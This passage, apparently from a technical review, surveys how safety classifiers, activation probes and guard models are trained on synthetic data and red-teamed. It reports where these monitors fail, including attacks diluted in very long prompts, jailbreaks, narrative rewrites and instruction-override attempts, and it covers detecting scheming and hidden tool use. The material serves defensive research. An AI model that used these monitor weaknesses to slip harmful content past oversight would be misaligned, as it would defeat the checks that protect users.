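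The matching-kind curves stopped at 80 examples, which is not many to support a claim about limits. A separate experiment provides better evidence. Checkervarty wrote a short prompt for each test set, generated 600 conversations from it and trained probes on up to 540 of them. The probes levelled off between 0.78 and 0.85 on three of the six instruction-following sets and approached 0.97 to 0.99 on the other three. The same generator wrote the training conversations for all six, so a short prompt was enough for it to produce useful examples of unjustified refusals but not of contradicted documents or biased answers.

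Some of the gap may come from the test labels. A language model that checked the labels in one set of harmful replies rejected about a sixth of the labels, mostly because they reflected the user's request and not the assistant's reply. A probe trained on real examples from the same source can learn this mistake and score well on the test. Correctly labelled generated examples would train the probe to give correct answers that the test's wrong labels count as errors.

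### What raised the level

Better descriptions of the missing conversations helped most. At 590 examples, switching from the general to the detailed prompt raised AUROC for instruction-following by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators. It raised the high-stakes score by 0.03 to 0.11 and the harmful score by at most 0.03.

Checkervarty also had Claude Opus 5 read examples from six of the test sets and write five long prompts for each. The choice of prompt changed the final AUROC by up to 0.23 but changed the half-gain size by less than a factor of 1.2, provided the prompt stayed close to the test set. Data from the best prompts matched or beat all the earlier generated data. However, Claude could describe the real inputs closely because it had read the test files, so a developer without such inputs might not get the same improvement.

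Red-teaming, or searching for inputs that a model gets wrong, produced a smaller gain. An attacker language model wrote conversations meant to fool the probe, and a judge labelled them. Each confident success went into the training data with a minimally edited version of the opposite class. After ten rounds, AUROC had risen by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes and less than 0.01 for harmful. No red-teamed probe beat the probe trained on the best prompted dataset for its concept. The gains also depended on telling the attacker and the judge which kinds of conversation the tests contained. Without that description, the gain for instruction-following fell to about 0.04.

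Pooling the output of several generators had mixed effects. Checkervarty combined sets of 50 examples from the general prompt:

- For high-stakes, average AUROC rose from 0.84 with one generator to 0.94 with four. The larger number of examples doesn't fully explain this, because no single generator exceeded 0.90 even with 590 examples from the same prompt.
- For harmful replies, pooling made little difference.
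- For instruction-following, the four-generator pool did worse than Llama's examples alone on four of the six test sets. Llama's small sets were much better than the others' for this concept, so pooling probably diluted them.

The best generator depended on the concept and the number of examples. For instruction-following, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best with 590 examples but trailed Llama by 0.08 with 80. For harmful replies, Llama was the worst at almost every dataset size. Filtering made no measurable difference, whether it removed examples with telltale words or rebalanced the forms of conversation.

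### Evidence from other classifiers

Checkervarty's claim that the concept determines the need for data rests on three concepts. The probes were small linear classifiers, and most experiments used one layer of one model, though the ranking of the concepts held on three smaller models. For about a third of the fitted curves, the half-gain size is uncertain by more than a factor of ten. The training procedure also used real examples to decide when to stop, which a developer without real data could not do.

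*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern of uneven transfer in lie detection. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statement worked well on the other four. A probe trained on a more unusual type of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five, so it usually ranked the examples the wrong way round. But a probe trained on all the types did well on all of them. The activations therefore contained a signal that worked for every type, and the poor transfer came from training on too few types.

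Training on more kinds of example gave less consistent results for guard models, which are much larger than probes. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on about 85,000 conversations, with replies written by a language model and labels based on a judge's scores. They left seven kinds of failure out of this data. At a 1% false positive rate, a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on. It caught an average of 39% across the seven kinds left out, from 83% of replies that tried to control the user to none of the insecure code.

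The researchers then added six of the seven kinds to the training data and tested on the seventh. A higher score might only mean that one of the six closely resembles the seventh, so they also trained six separate models, each with just one of the six kinds added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of these models flagged it. If the single model trained on all six kinds catches more than the six models combined, the variety itself has helped.

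| Kind left out | Caught by any of six separate models | Caught by one model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 58% | 82% |
| Hidden tool use | 24% | 41% |
| Lies about failed or missing tools | 28% | 31% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 2% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 59% | 58% |
| Controlling replies | 91% | 89% |
| Jailbreaks | 69% | 61% |

Breadth clearly helped detect scheming for all six base models tested, but the gain on hidden tool use disappeared for two of them. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit, because six models with a 1% false positive rate each can together flag up to 6% of safe conversations. Still, no amount of breadth in this experiment made insecure code easy to detect, and the best result, from a larger model, was about 10%.

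Harmless examples need variety too. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard model whose only harmless training examples were hard negatives, safe requests containing words associated with harm. The model gave 7–11% of ordinary chatbot prompts a score close to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.9995 to avoid flagging them cut recall to 40%, so the gap in the harmless examples led the model to miss harmful prompts. Adding ordinary prompts back to the training data fixed the problem, but increasing the number of hard negatives from 450 to 1,500 brought no further benefit.

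### A blind spot that a different probe removed

In Kramár and colleagues' study of Gemini, both the training data and the probe's design affected how well the probe detected requests for help with cyberattacks. The standard training data contained short attacks, multi-turn attacks, and harmless prompts, including hard negatives. Four kinds of input appeared only in the tests: attacks placed in very long prompts, long harmless prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini had rewritten as narratives.

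The researchers began with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. They compared it with the same type of probe trained on both the standard data and long inputs, and with a redesigned probe trained only on the standard data. The table shows the share of attacks missed, except in the last row, which shows the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged.

| Test inputs | In standard training data | Attention probe | Attention probe with long training inputs | Redesigned probe |
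|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Yes | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| Attacks in long prompts | No | 87.88% | 1.34% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | No | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% |
| Long harmless prompts | No | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Whether the training data included a kind of attack was a poor predictor of how well the probe caught it. The probe caught nearly all the known jailbreaks without training on any, probably because most of them add to or alter a short attack that remains recognizable. It missed over a third of the multi-turn attacks despite training on that kind, but the training set had only 41 of them.

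The failure on long prompts comes largely from how the attention probe combines tokens. If token j has an attention score aⱼ, its weight is

weight = exp(aⱼ) / Σ exp(aᵢ)

with the sum taken over all the tokens. Suppose an attack has 50 tokens, each with an attention score 5 points higher than every other token's. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the attack gets 89% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the average length of the long harmless prompts, it gets 0.8%. The probe may recognize the attack perfectly well at those 50 tokens and still give the whole prompt a low score.

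One remedy, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, is to use the highest score of any token instead of an average, so that extra harmless text can't dilute the result. But a long prompt contains more tokens that might score highly by chance. One version missed 0.4% of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with more parts wrongly flagged 82%.

As a compromise, the redesigned probe in the table takes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of a single odd token and prevents text elsewhere in the prompt from diluting an attack. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it found a design that missed 4.8% of the long attacks.

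Long inputs made training 22 times as expensive, mainly because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. They also cut the attention probe's combined error score from 3.5% to 2.4%. The new designs achieved most of that improvement without training on long inputs. The redesigned probe scored 2.64% and the AlphaEvolve probe 2.53%, though the differences among the best designs are within the margin of error. AlphaEvolve did use long examples to decide which designs to keep.

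Guard models that read text have the same weakness. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that average recall on unsafe content fell by 50 percentage points as inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, while accuracy on safe content barely changed. When the researchers filled the long inputs with repeated copies of the unsafe text instead of harmless text, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from diluting the unsafe text with harmless text, and the rest from length itself.

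Changing the classifier's input can also improve transfer between kinds of example. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), datasets of sycophantic replies fall into two groups, and probes transfer well within each group but poorly between them. Reducing the activations to three directions associated with a model's persona improved transfer between the groups without new training data, but some probes did worse on new examples from the dataset they had been trained on.

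Feng, Srivastava and colleagues added a second detector that flags conversations unlike the training data. One version raised average recall on the missing kinds from 39% to 45%, but it flagged 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 8%, with no loss of recall.

No single probe design is best for every kind of input. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained several designs on 28 of 29 datasets at a time and tested them on the one left out. More complex probes did better overall, but on one dataset of attacks against AI agents, the simple linear probe had the highest recall and MultiMax the lowest. For long records of agents at work, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses a probe that carries information forward from earlier parts of the record, and trains it with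 labels that mark which parts are harmful instead of one label for the whole record.

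## Generating training data from a written policy

A developer who wants many kinds of example first has to decide which kinds to generate. Checkervarty had the test sets available when describing these kinds, but few developers do. Constitutional Classifiers, a method Anthropic published in January 2025, takes the kinds from a written policy instead. The policy lists categories of harmful and harmless content, and a language model writes examples of each. A person can spot a missing category much more easily in such a list than in a million generated messages.

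### From a list of categories to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues call the policy a constitution. Their most detailed example concerns chemical weapons. From it they built an input classifier, which reads the user's message, and an output classifier, which reads the model's reply. They worked in seven steps:

1. They wrote a list of harmful categories, such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and a much longer list of harmless ones.
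2. A helpful-only model, which is a language model trained to help with any request and not to refuse, wrote user messages for the categories. It then wrote harmful and harmless replies to them.
3. A prompted model looked for refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes produces, and the developers discarded them.
4. The developers transformed the remaining text by translating it, paraphrasing it, changing the instructions around it or applying known jailbreaks (ways of presenting a request that get a model to answer despite its safety training). They also combined these transformations.
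5. They added a pool of ordinary harmless messages and replies that didn't come from the lists.
6. They fine-tuned language models on this data.
7. They chose a threshold for each of the two classifiers.

The transformations, like domain randomization, vary the form of an example but should preserve its meaning and therefore its label.

The developers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the system could flag at most 5% of single messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

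The harmless list has three groups: harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of cooking or cleaning products; harmless topics outside chemistry; and harmful topics unrelated to chemical weapons, such as running a Ponzi scheme. A request about a Ponzi scheme is a negative example because the classifier is meant to recognize only chemical weapons. Some harmless entries reuse words from the harmful list in an innocent sense, such as the "purification" of natural gas. They have the same purpose as the Qwen Team's question about making a cake.

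The starting model also mattered. With the same training data, classifiers built from a base model did best. Models with safety training were worse starting points, probably because they had already learned a broader idea of harm that conflicts with the narrow policy.

### Early evidence on attacks

The main automated test used ten questions about chemical weapons, presented in thousands of different ways. The developers held out 5,681 attempts that used transformations absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. The developers had tuned the classifiers' thresholds on attacks from the same dataset, which probably improved this result somewhat.

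The held-out attempts took new forms, but all of them pursued the same ten questions, on a topic that the written policy covers in detail. The result is therefore good evidence that training on some transformations prepares a classifier for others. It provides no evidence about how well the classifier handles harmful subjects that the policy leaves out.

Even in form, the held-out attempts were new mainly to the input classifier. The output classifier did better on them than on the familiar ones, although one would expect unfamiliar inputs to be harder. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. The new transformations changed the messages but not necessarily the replies, so the replies may have looked much like those in training. Some of the new attacks also made the guarded model write worse replies, which may have made the classifier more likely to flag them.

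In two further experiments, the classifiers caught more attacks at a fixed false positive rate as the developers increased the amount of training data, and generally caught more as they increased the number of transformations. The transformation experiment used a quarter of the full training data, so its gain appears to come from variety rather than volume. This matches the robotics result with textures, although here volume helped too.

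Sharma and colleagues come closest to testing the synthetic data as a whole when they compare their fine-tuned classifiers with prompted ones. They prompted the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a description of the task, and in one version added 32 examples. The classifiers fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku were more robust and added fewer refusals. So the smaller model learned something from the generated examples that the larger one did not get from a description. The paper does not compare the generated examples with real or human-written harmful requests.

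Anthropic also paid people to attack an earlier prototype, which followed a different policy on dangerous science. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

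That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a system that refuses so much will stop many attacks regardless of what it has learned. Replaying a random tenth of the testers' prompts gives a better comparison. About 14% of them succeeded against ordinary safety training alone, compared with 0.5% against the prototype's classifiers. An improved version let even fewer through while wrongly refusing about 1.74% of traffic, so the resistance didn't depend on refusing so much. However, the testers had adapted their attacks to the prototype and had no chance to adapt them to the improved version.

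Anthropic later wrote that a bug-bounty programme for the first-generation system found one universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper reports none, so the two accounts may cover different rounds of testing.

### Why the harmless list helps catch attacks

The improved system for chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals, on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. Its developers had changed the policy, the amount of data, the transformations, the training settings and the thresholds, so the fall from 44% can't be credited to any one of these changes. They did, however, test the effect of the harmless list separately.

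In that experiment, they removed all the examples generated from the harmless list but kept the pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the generated examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, likely because it allowed a lower threshold. As with the guard model whose only harmless examples were hard negatives, a classifier that gives harmless messages high scores needs a higher threshold to stay within the limit on false positives, so it misses more attacks.

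The developers then removed the three groups of harmless categories one at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. The pool of ordinary text evidently could not replace any of the groups. In preliminary work, the developers also reduced false positives by finding topics that one version refused too often, adding them to the list and retraining.

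The remaining false positives were concentrated in chemistry. On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% beyond those that Claude itself refused, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The false positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. A chemist could therefore find the system close to unusable even though its average refusal rate was low.

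Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to limited ability, because larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes when robustness was held constant. A coverage gap could also be the cause, since the harmless list is mostly everyday and school chemistry, with few entries that resemble a graduate exam. The effect of size fits both explanations, because a larger model knows more chemistry and can extrapolate further from an incomplete list. Adding advanced harmless chemistry to the list and retraining a classifier of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

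### When examples near the boundary become noise

The prototype's training data also included attacks that a language model wrote automatically from descriptions of known techniques. These improved the prototype, but the developers left them out of the later system. The supposedly harmless examples from this process were too similar to the harmful categories, so they made the training data noisier.

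Hard negatives help only if they are harmless, and experts rejected about a third of the harmless labels in Neuwinger and colleagues' data. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that generated attacks get harmful answers from a helpful-only model, and keeping harmless examples away from the boundary between harmless and harmful. They say they haven't tested all of their practical advice in controlled experiments.

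### The 2026 system

Fixing weaknesses found in later testing required reading a message and its reply together, so the design had to change as well as the data. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, compares four systems trained on synthetic data from a written policy. The first has separate input and output classifiers. The second uses a single classifier that reads both sides. The third puts a small classifier of this type in front of a larger one, and the fourth replaces the small classifier with a linear probe.

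The table counts serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Test queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
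| One classifier for both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first two rows nearly isolate the effect of the design change. The developers ran their standard input classifier on the message together with the reply as it was being generated, without training it specially for this role. The rate of serious weaknesses fell by about half. But there were so few weaknesses that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two systems were equally robust. Pooling the three later systems, which all read both the message and the reply, gives 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a rate this low only about 5% of the time, but those systems also differ in other ways.

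Most of the drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to the final system's 0.05% already appears in the first row of the table, where the older design refused 0.073% of traffic. By then, the developers had recalibrated that design's thresholds, and it followed a broader policy and guarded a different model. Better training data may have contributed to the drop, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

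Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The experiments with the probe say more about the data. The developers trained it on about a quarter of the available examples because adding the rest brought no improvement, a plateau like those in Checkervarty's experiments. They also had to deal with a labelling problem. Each generated conversation has one label, but the probe gives a score after every token, and the opening of a harmful reply is often harmless. If a harmful and a harmless reply begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the score for those words towards 0.5. The developers therefore weighted the error at token t by

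wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum covers all scored positions, and τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. A token that the probe considers harmless gets little weight, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless reply gets a large weight.

The probe and the fine-tuned classifiers learned from the same kind of generated data, but the classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's caught more attacks than using either alone. Some of their errors must therefore come from how each model processes a conversation rather than from gaps in the examples. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

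### Many generators and paired examples

Three other guard models from 2026 start from written rules or known cases but vary their generated data in different ways. *SingGuard-NSFA*, from Ant Group, uses many generators. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) presents the same cases in several formats. *Fence*, from JPMorgan Chase, refines the prompt for one narrow rule at a time. None of the three papers compares its generated data with an equal amount of real harmful data.

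| Guard model | Source of the kinds | Harmless examples | Size of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SingGuard-NSFA* | 185 written definitions of risks | Generated in pairs with harmful ones | About 1.2 million examples |
| UniGuard, by Pham and colleagues | 1,000 public cases in up to five formats | Public and generated | 8,482 examples |
| *Fence* | One written rule per application | Real user queries | 250 or 500 generated queries, plus as many real ones |

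SingGuard-NSFA protects AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. To create examples for it, 74 open language models were given each definition and asked for pairs, one risky and one harmless but similar in wording. In one harmless example, a user asks the assistant to answer more concisely "from now on", a phrase that also appears in attempts to override an assistant's instructions.

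A separate model then labelled every example, and the developers discarded those where its label disagreed with the intended one. They translated the rest into 132 languages, repeated the check, and had a larger model label everything again. They removed near-duplicates within the harmful set and within the harmless set, but not between the two, because a harmful message and a nearly identical harmless one make the most informative contrast. Sharma and colleagues found this kind of example too noisy, but these developers checked the labels more. The checks can't correct an error that all the models share.

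The developers could also use the written definitions to look for coverage gaps before generating any data. They compared their list with three published by OWASP, a non-profit organization for software security, and found that their list covered 8 of 10, 8 of 17 and 6 of 10 items. Most of the missing items involve several agents, the surrounding system or more than one message. More generated data would not close those gaps, because the guard model reads only one message at a time.

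The largest model had an F1 of 96.95% on the developers' own test of user messages and 91.29% on a test built from five public benchmarks. Recall fell only slightly, from 98.64% to 97.58%, but precision fell from 95.32% to 85.76%. Given the number of examples in each test, these figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 4% to 33%. The paired examples did not prevent this, but the outside test is harsh. Its harmless items, like its harmful ones, come from collections of attacks, and they were labelled harmless by a majority vote of seven models. Some may be mislabelled, and the best competing model flagged about 73% of the harmless items.

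To measure what the synthetic data added to an existing classifier, the developers froze Llama Guard 3 and trained small classification layers on top of it using only that data. F1 on their own test of user messages rose by 17.6 points, from 67.66% to 85.23%. On the public benchmarks it rose by only 3.0 points, from 82.28% to 85.26%, and precision fell slightly. The synthetic data therefore improved results on data from other sources, but a developer who looked only at the first test would overestimate that gain almost sixfold.

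Another experiment compared the first round of generated data, a second round that used examples from the first as seeds, and both together. Using both rounds instead of only the first roughly doubled the number of examples about user messages, but raised the largest model's F1 on the developers' own test only from 96.70% to 96.95%. On the public benchmarks, the second round alone did as well as both together. No experiment removed the paired harmless examples or used fewer generators, so the effect of each is unknown.

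### The same case in several formats

Pham and colleagues started with 1,000 cases from publicly available safety datasets. They kept the original prompts and replies. They also used a language model without refusal training to turn each case into conversations, records of an agent using tools, and records of several agents working together. The agent records include nearly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

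They then fine-tuned the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters. As well as the usual classification loss, they used a contrastive loss that pulls together the internal representations of examples from the same case with the same label:

loss = −log [ exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢₐ/τ) ]

Here sᵢₚ is the similarity between example i and a matching example p, the sum covers all the examples compared with i, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar examples. The loss is small when i is much closer to its match than to the others. Another loss penalizes confidence that exceeds the model's accuracy on other versions of the same case.

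The researchers tested the model on ATBench, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, three benchmarks with formats or policies that were new to it. Average F1 rose from 23.6% for the original Qwen3Guard to 68.7%. Training on the same data without the two additional losses gave 55.7%. About 70% of the improvement came from the generated data and a new classification layer, and the rest came from the two losses, which the model used to learn from matched versions. Average F1 on eight standard tests of prompts and replies fell by only 0.35 points.

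Removing one format at a time shows how far the formats can replace one another:

| Format removed | Change on ATBench | Change on PolicyGuardBench | Change on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent records | −4.1 | −4.3 | −1.1 |
| Multi-agent records | −3.3 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Prompts, replies or conversations | −0.4 or less | −0.3 or less | −0.2 or less |

Single-agent records make up 47% of the data, so removing them reduced the amount of data as well as its variety. The modest drop suggests that multi-agent records partly compensate, but Pham and colleagues did not remove both together. They also added examples with explicit policies, based on the training portion of PolicyGuardBench. F1 rose from 64.8% to 70.3% on that benchmark but by less than half a point on the other two, so these examples helped mainly on the test that matched them. Pham and colleagues caution that generated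 records may be simpler than those of real agents.

### Narrow rules with few examples

For Fence, JPMorgan's researchers built two classifiers. One detects off-topic questions to a chatbot for a cash-management product, and the other detects attempts to override the instructions of a search tool for financial reports. The researchers had real harmless queries from both applications but too few unsafe ones to train on, so they generated all the unsafe training examples.

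Their method tries to narrow the reality gap by making generated examples look real, unlike methods that reward a generator for finding a classifier's errors. A generator uses the written rule and some real harmless queries to write unsafe ones. A second model, the discriminator, sees one real and one generated query, guesses which is real and explains its guess. A third model uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt, and the cycle repeats.

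The test data were all real queries labelled by people. The researchers trained the same small model on data from the full process and on data from a single pass through the generator. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries.

| Task | Single pass | Full process | GPT-5.2 with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic questions | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Attempts to override instructions | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

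This is the clearest evidence from these pipelines that how developers generate data affects accuracy on real inputs. For off-topic questions, labeling every query safe would give a macro F1 of about 0.44, so the single-pass data was nearly useless. The full process made the classifier useful, though its score is still low and the test had only 46 off-topic queries.

The design also carries a risk because every unsafe training example was generated and every safe one was real. A classifier could separate them perfectly by detecting generated text. It would then label nearly all real traffic safe, which is roughly what happened with the single-pass data for off-topic questions. A similar problem affected the discriminator, which was supposed to judge whether a query was real. When the researchers let its prompt change during the process, the discriminator drifted toward judging whether the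 query was safe, so they had to keep the prompt fixed.

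## Searching for a classifier's errors and adding real examples

In the pipelines above, developers mostly choose what to generate before the classifier exists. They can also start with a trained classifier, find inputs it gets wrong, generate more examples like them, check the labels and retrain. Repeating this cycle adds examples where the classifier is weak.

The search can only find errors among the inputs it tries. If it tries N inputs, a share qₖ of them belongs to kind k, and the classifier's error rate on that kind is eₖ, then

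expected errors found of kind k = N · qₖ · eₖ

When a language model proposes the inputs, qₖ is how often it writes that kind. If it never does, the search finds none of the classifier's errors on that kind, however large N is and however badly the classifier performs. When the inputs come from real traffic, qₖ is the kind's share of that traffic, which may be tiny but is above zero for anything that users send. People testing by hand can try a kind that is rare in both the model's output and real traffic, though they can't try many inputs.

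### Rewarding a generator for difficulty

Ilin and colleagues trained a classifier with 300 million parameters, which is small for a guard model. They measured its loss on each training example, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the example's label. They discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss, since many were probably mislabelled, and kept the remaining examples whose loss was above average. They then fine-tuned a larger generator on these hard examples, had it write 10,000 more and trained the classifier on those.

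They also tried reinforcement learning, with the classifier's loss as the generator's reward. The table shows results on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots. The area under the precision–recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall.

| Training data | F1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets only | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
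| Plus examples after reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Plus examples after a second round of it | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator improved the classifier's area under the curve but lowered its F1. F1 is measured at a single threshold, so the classifier probably ranked messages better while its scores shifted, and a new threshold might have restored F1. On three other test sets, F1 rose by 2 to 3.5 points. Reinforcement learning did not add to these gains, and a second round of it clearly hurt performance.

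The reward explains why the generator drifted into writing mislabelled examples. If the classifier gives a harmful message a 99% probability of being harmful, the reward is −log 0.99, or 0.01, with the correct label and −log 0.01, or 4.6, with the label "safe". A correctly labelled message that the classifier scores at 50% has a reward of only 0.69. Mislabelling an easy message therefore produces over six times the reward of writing a truly ambiguous one, and it is much easier to do. With less constrained forms of reinforcement learning, the generator broke down and produced strings of repeated words and symbols.

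The classifier also stayed weak on OpenAI's public moderation dataset, where its F1 was 0.615, compared with 0.814 for an existing model. Ilin and colleagues suspect that this dataset contains categories of harm that their training data lacked. Their generator learned from hard examples in the same data, so it was unlikely to produce examples of those categories.

### Images that stop matching their labels

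The labelling problem is easier to see in images, because anyone can tell when a picture meant to show a cat shows a tiger instead. Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, studied generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. Earlier methods nudge each step towards a picture that the classifier gets wrong. They can do this by drawing something that isn't a cat, and some of the "cats" they drew look more like tigers. The classifier is then right not to call the picture a cat, and retraining it on the picture with the label "cat" teaches it that tigers are cats.

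Yu and colleagues add a second term to the score that guides each step:

score = loss( f(x), y ) + λ · similarity(x, y)

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for picture x, y is the intended category, and λ is the weight on the second term. A separate model, trained to match pictures with captions, measures how well the picture fits the category's name. The generator also receives a numerical description typical of real pictures in the category.

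The researchers retrained classifiers with the generated pictures added to the real ones. On NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied surroundings, one classifier had an accuracy of 82.5% with real pictures alone. Its accuracy fell to 77.9% with pictures from an earlier method added and rose to 85.9% with pictures from the new method. Pictures from the same generator that were not made to fool the classifier gave 82.9%, so difficult examples helped more than ordinary ones as long as their labels remained correct. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the same type of classifier gained only 0.7 points. The researchers infer from sample pictures and the drops in accuracy that the earlier method produced false labels, but that method also used a different image generator, which may account for part of the difference.

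Text can drift in the same way. For example, Casula and colleagues' models turned hateful posts into harmless ones. A developer who counts these rewrites as successful attacks will overestimate the classifier's weakness, and retraining the classifier on them labeled as harmful will raise its false positive rate.

### Rewriting examples and checking each one

GRAID, the method by Rad and colleagues, starts from 600 examples per class and spreads new examples around existing ones in two stages. It checks for changed labels but doesn't look for a particular classifier's errors.

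In the first stage, a program converts each text into a single list of numbers by adding up the embeddings of its tokens, which are the lists of numbers that stand for them inside a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write a text from this sum t and the name of the class, using the loss

loss = cross-entropy + 3 · Σ wᵢ · ‖t − eᵢ‖

The cross-entropy term trains the model to reproduce the original text. In the other term, eᵢ is the embedding of token i in the output, and wᵢ is its weight. The weight is largest for tokens already close to t, so this term pulls part of the output towards the target. A sum doesn't record word order, so the model can't recover the text exactly and writes a variant.

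In the second stage, another language model rewrites the examples according to a list of permitted changes. An embedding model checks that each rewrite differs enough from its source. A judge checks that the label still holds and that the rewrite makes at least one of the permitted changes. If a rewrite fails, it goes back to the generator with an explanation. Rad and colleagues trained two small classifiers on data from two public collections, BeaverTails and WildGuard, and measured macro F1:

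| Test data and classifier | Original examples | Plus first stage | Plus both stages | Both stages, rewrites unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Checking the rewrites improved scores by 1 to 5 points. On BeaverTails, ModernBERT did worse with unchecked rewrites than with none. Its F1 on WildGuard's "controversial topics" also fell from 0.76 to 0.70, even though its overall score rose.

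The main experiments don't compare GRAID with adding an equal number of real examples, although the researchers had drawn their 600 examples per class from larger datasets. Each generated text is also based on an existing example and must keep that example's label, so the method produces variations on known examples. It is not designed to find categories missing from the original data.

### Attacks that stay in known categories

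Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, tested whether automatic attacks can produce comments in a new category of toxicity. They used public comments that people had sorted into five types: insults, threats, obscenity, sexually explicit remarks and attacks on a person's identity. For each type in turn, they took 25 toxic comments of other types and used several methods to alter them. They counted how many results fooled Google's Perspective toxicity classifier, how many belonged to the type left out, and how many did both.

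| Method | Fooled the classifier | Belonged to the type left out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 6–20% | 10–34% | 0–2% |
| Rewriting with GPT-2 | 35–49% | 5–14% | 0–5% |
| Naming a type of toxicity, then rewriting towards it | 22–32% | 14–26% | 1–5% |

The ranges cover the five types. In the last method, PaLM 2, a large Google model, first suggested forms of toxicity such as misogyny and then rewrote the comment to fit one of them. This produced comments of the missing type more often than rewriting with GPT-2 did, but at most about one result in twenty was of that type and also fooled the classifier.

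These percentages are rough. Each comes from samples of 50 comments, so 5% is two or three comments. PaLM 2 also classified each comment by type, and it was right on only 76–86% of comments that people had labelled. Synonym replacement seldom changes what a comment is about, so its 34% for obscenity probably includes many misclassified comments. The success measure also assumes that every altered comment is still toxic.

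For every method and every type, the share of comments that both reached the missing type and fooled the classifier is smaller than the product of the two separate shares. Comments that reached the missing type were therefore less likely than the others to fool the classifier. This makes sense if Perspective had already learned all five types, since each type was missing only from the 25 starting comments. The experiment thus measures how far a generator moves from its starting examples but can't show how many unknown weaknesses the classifier has.

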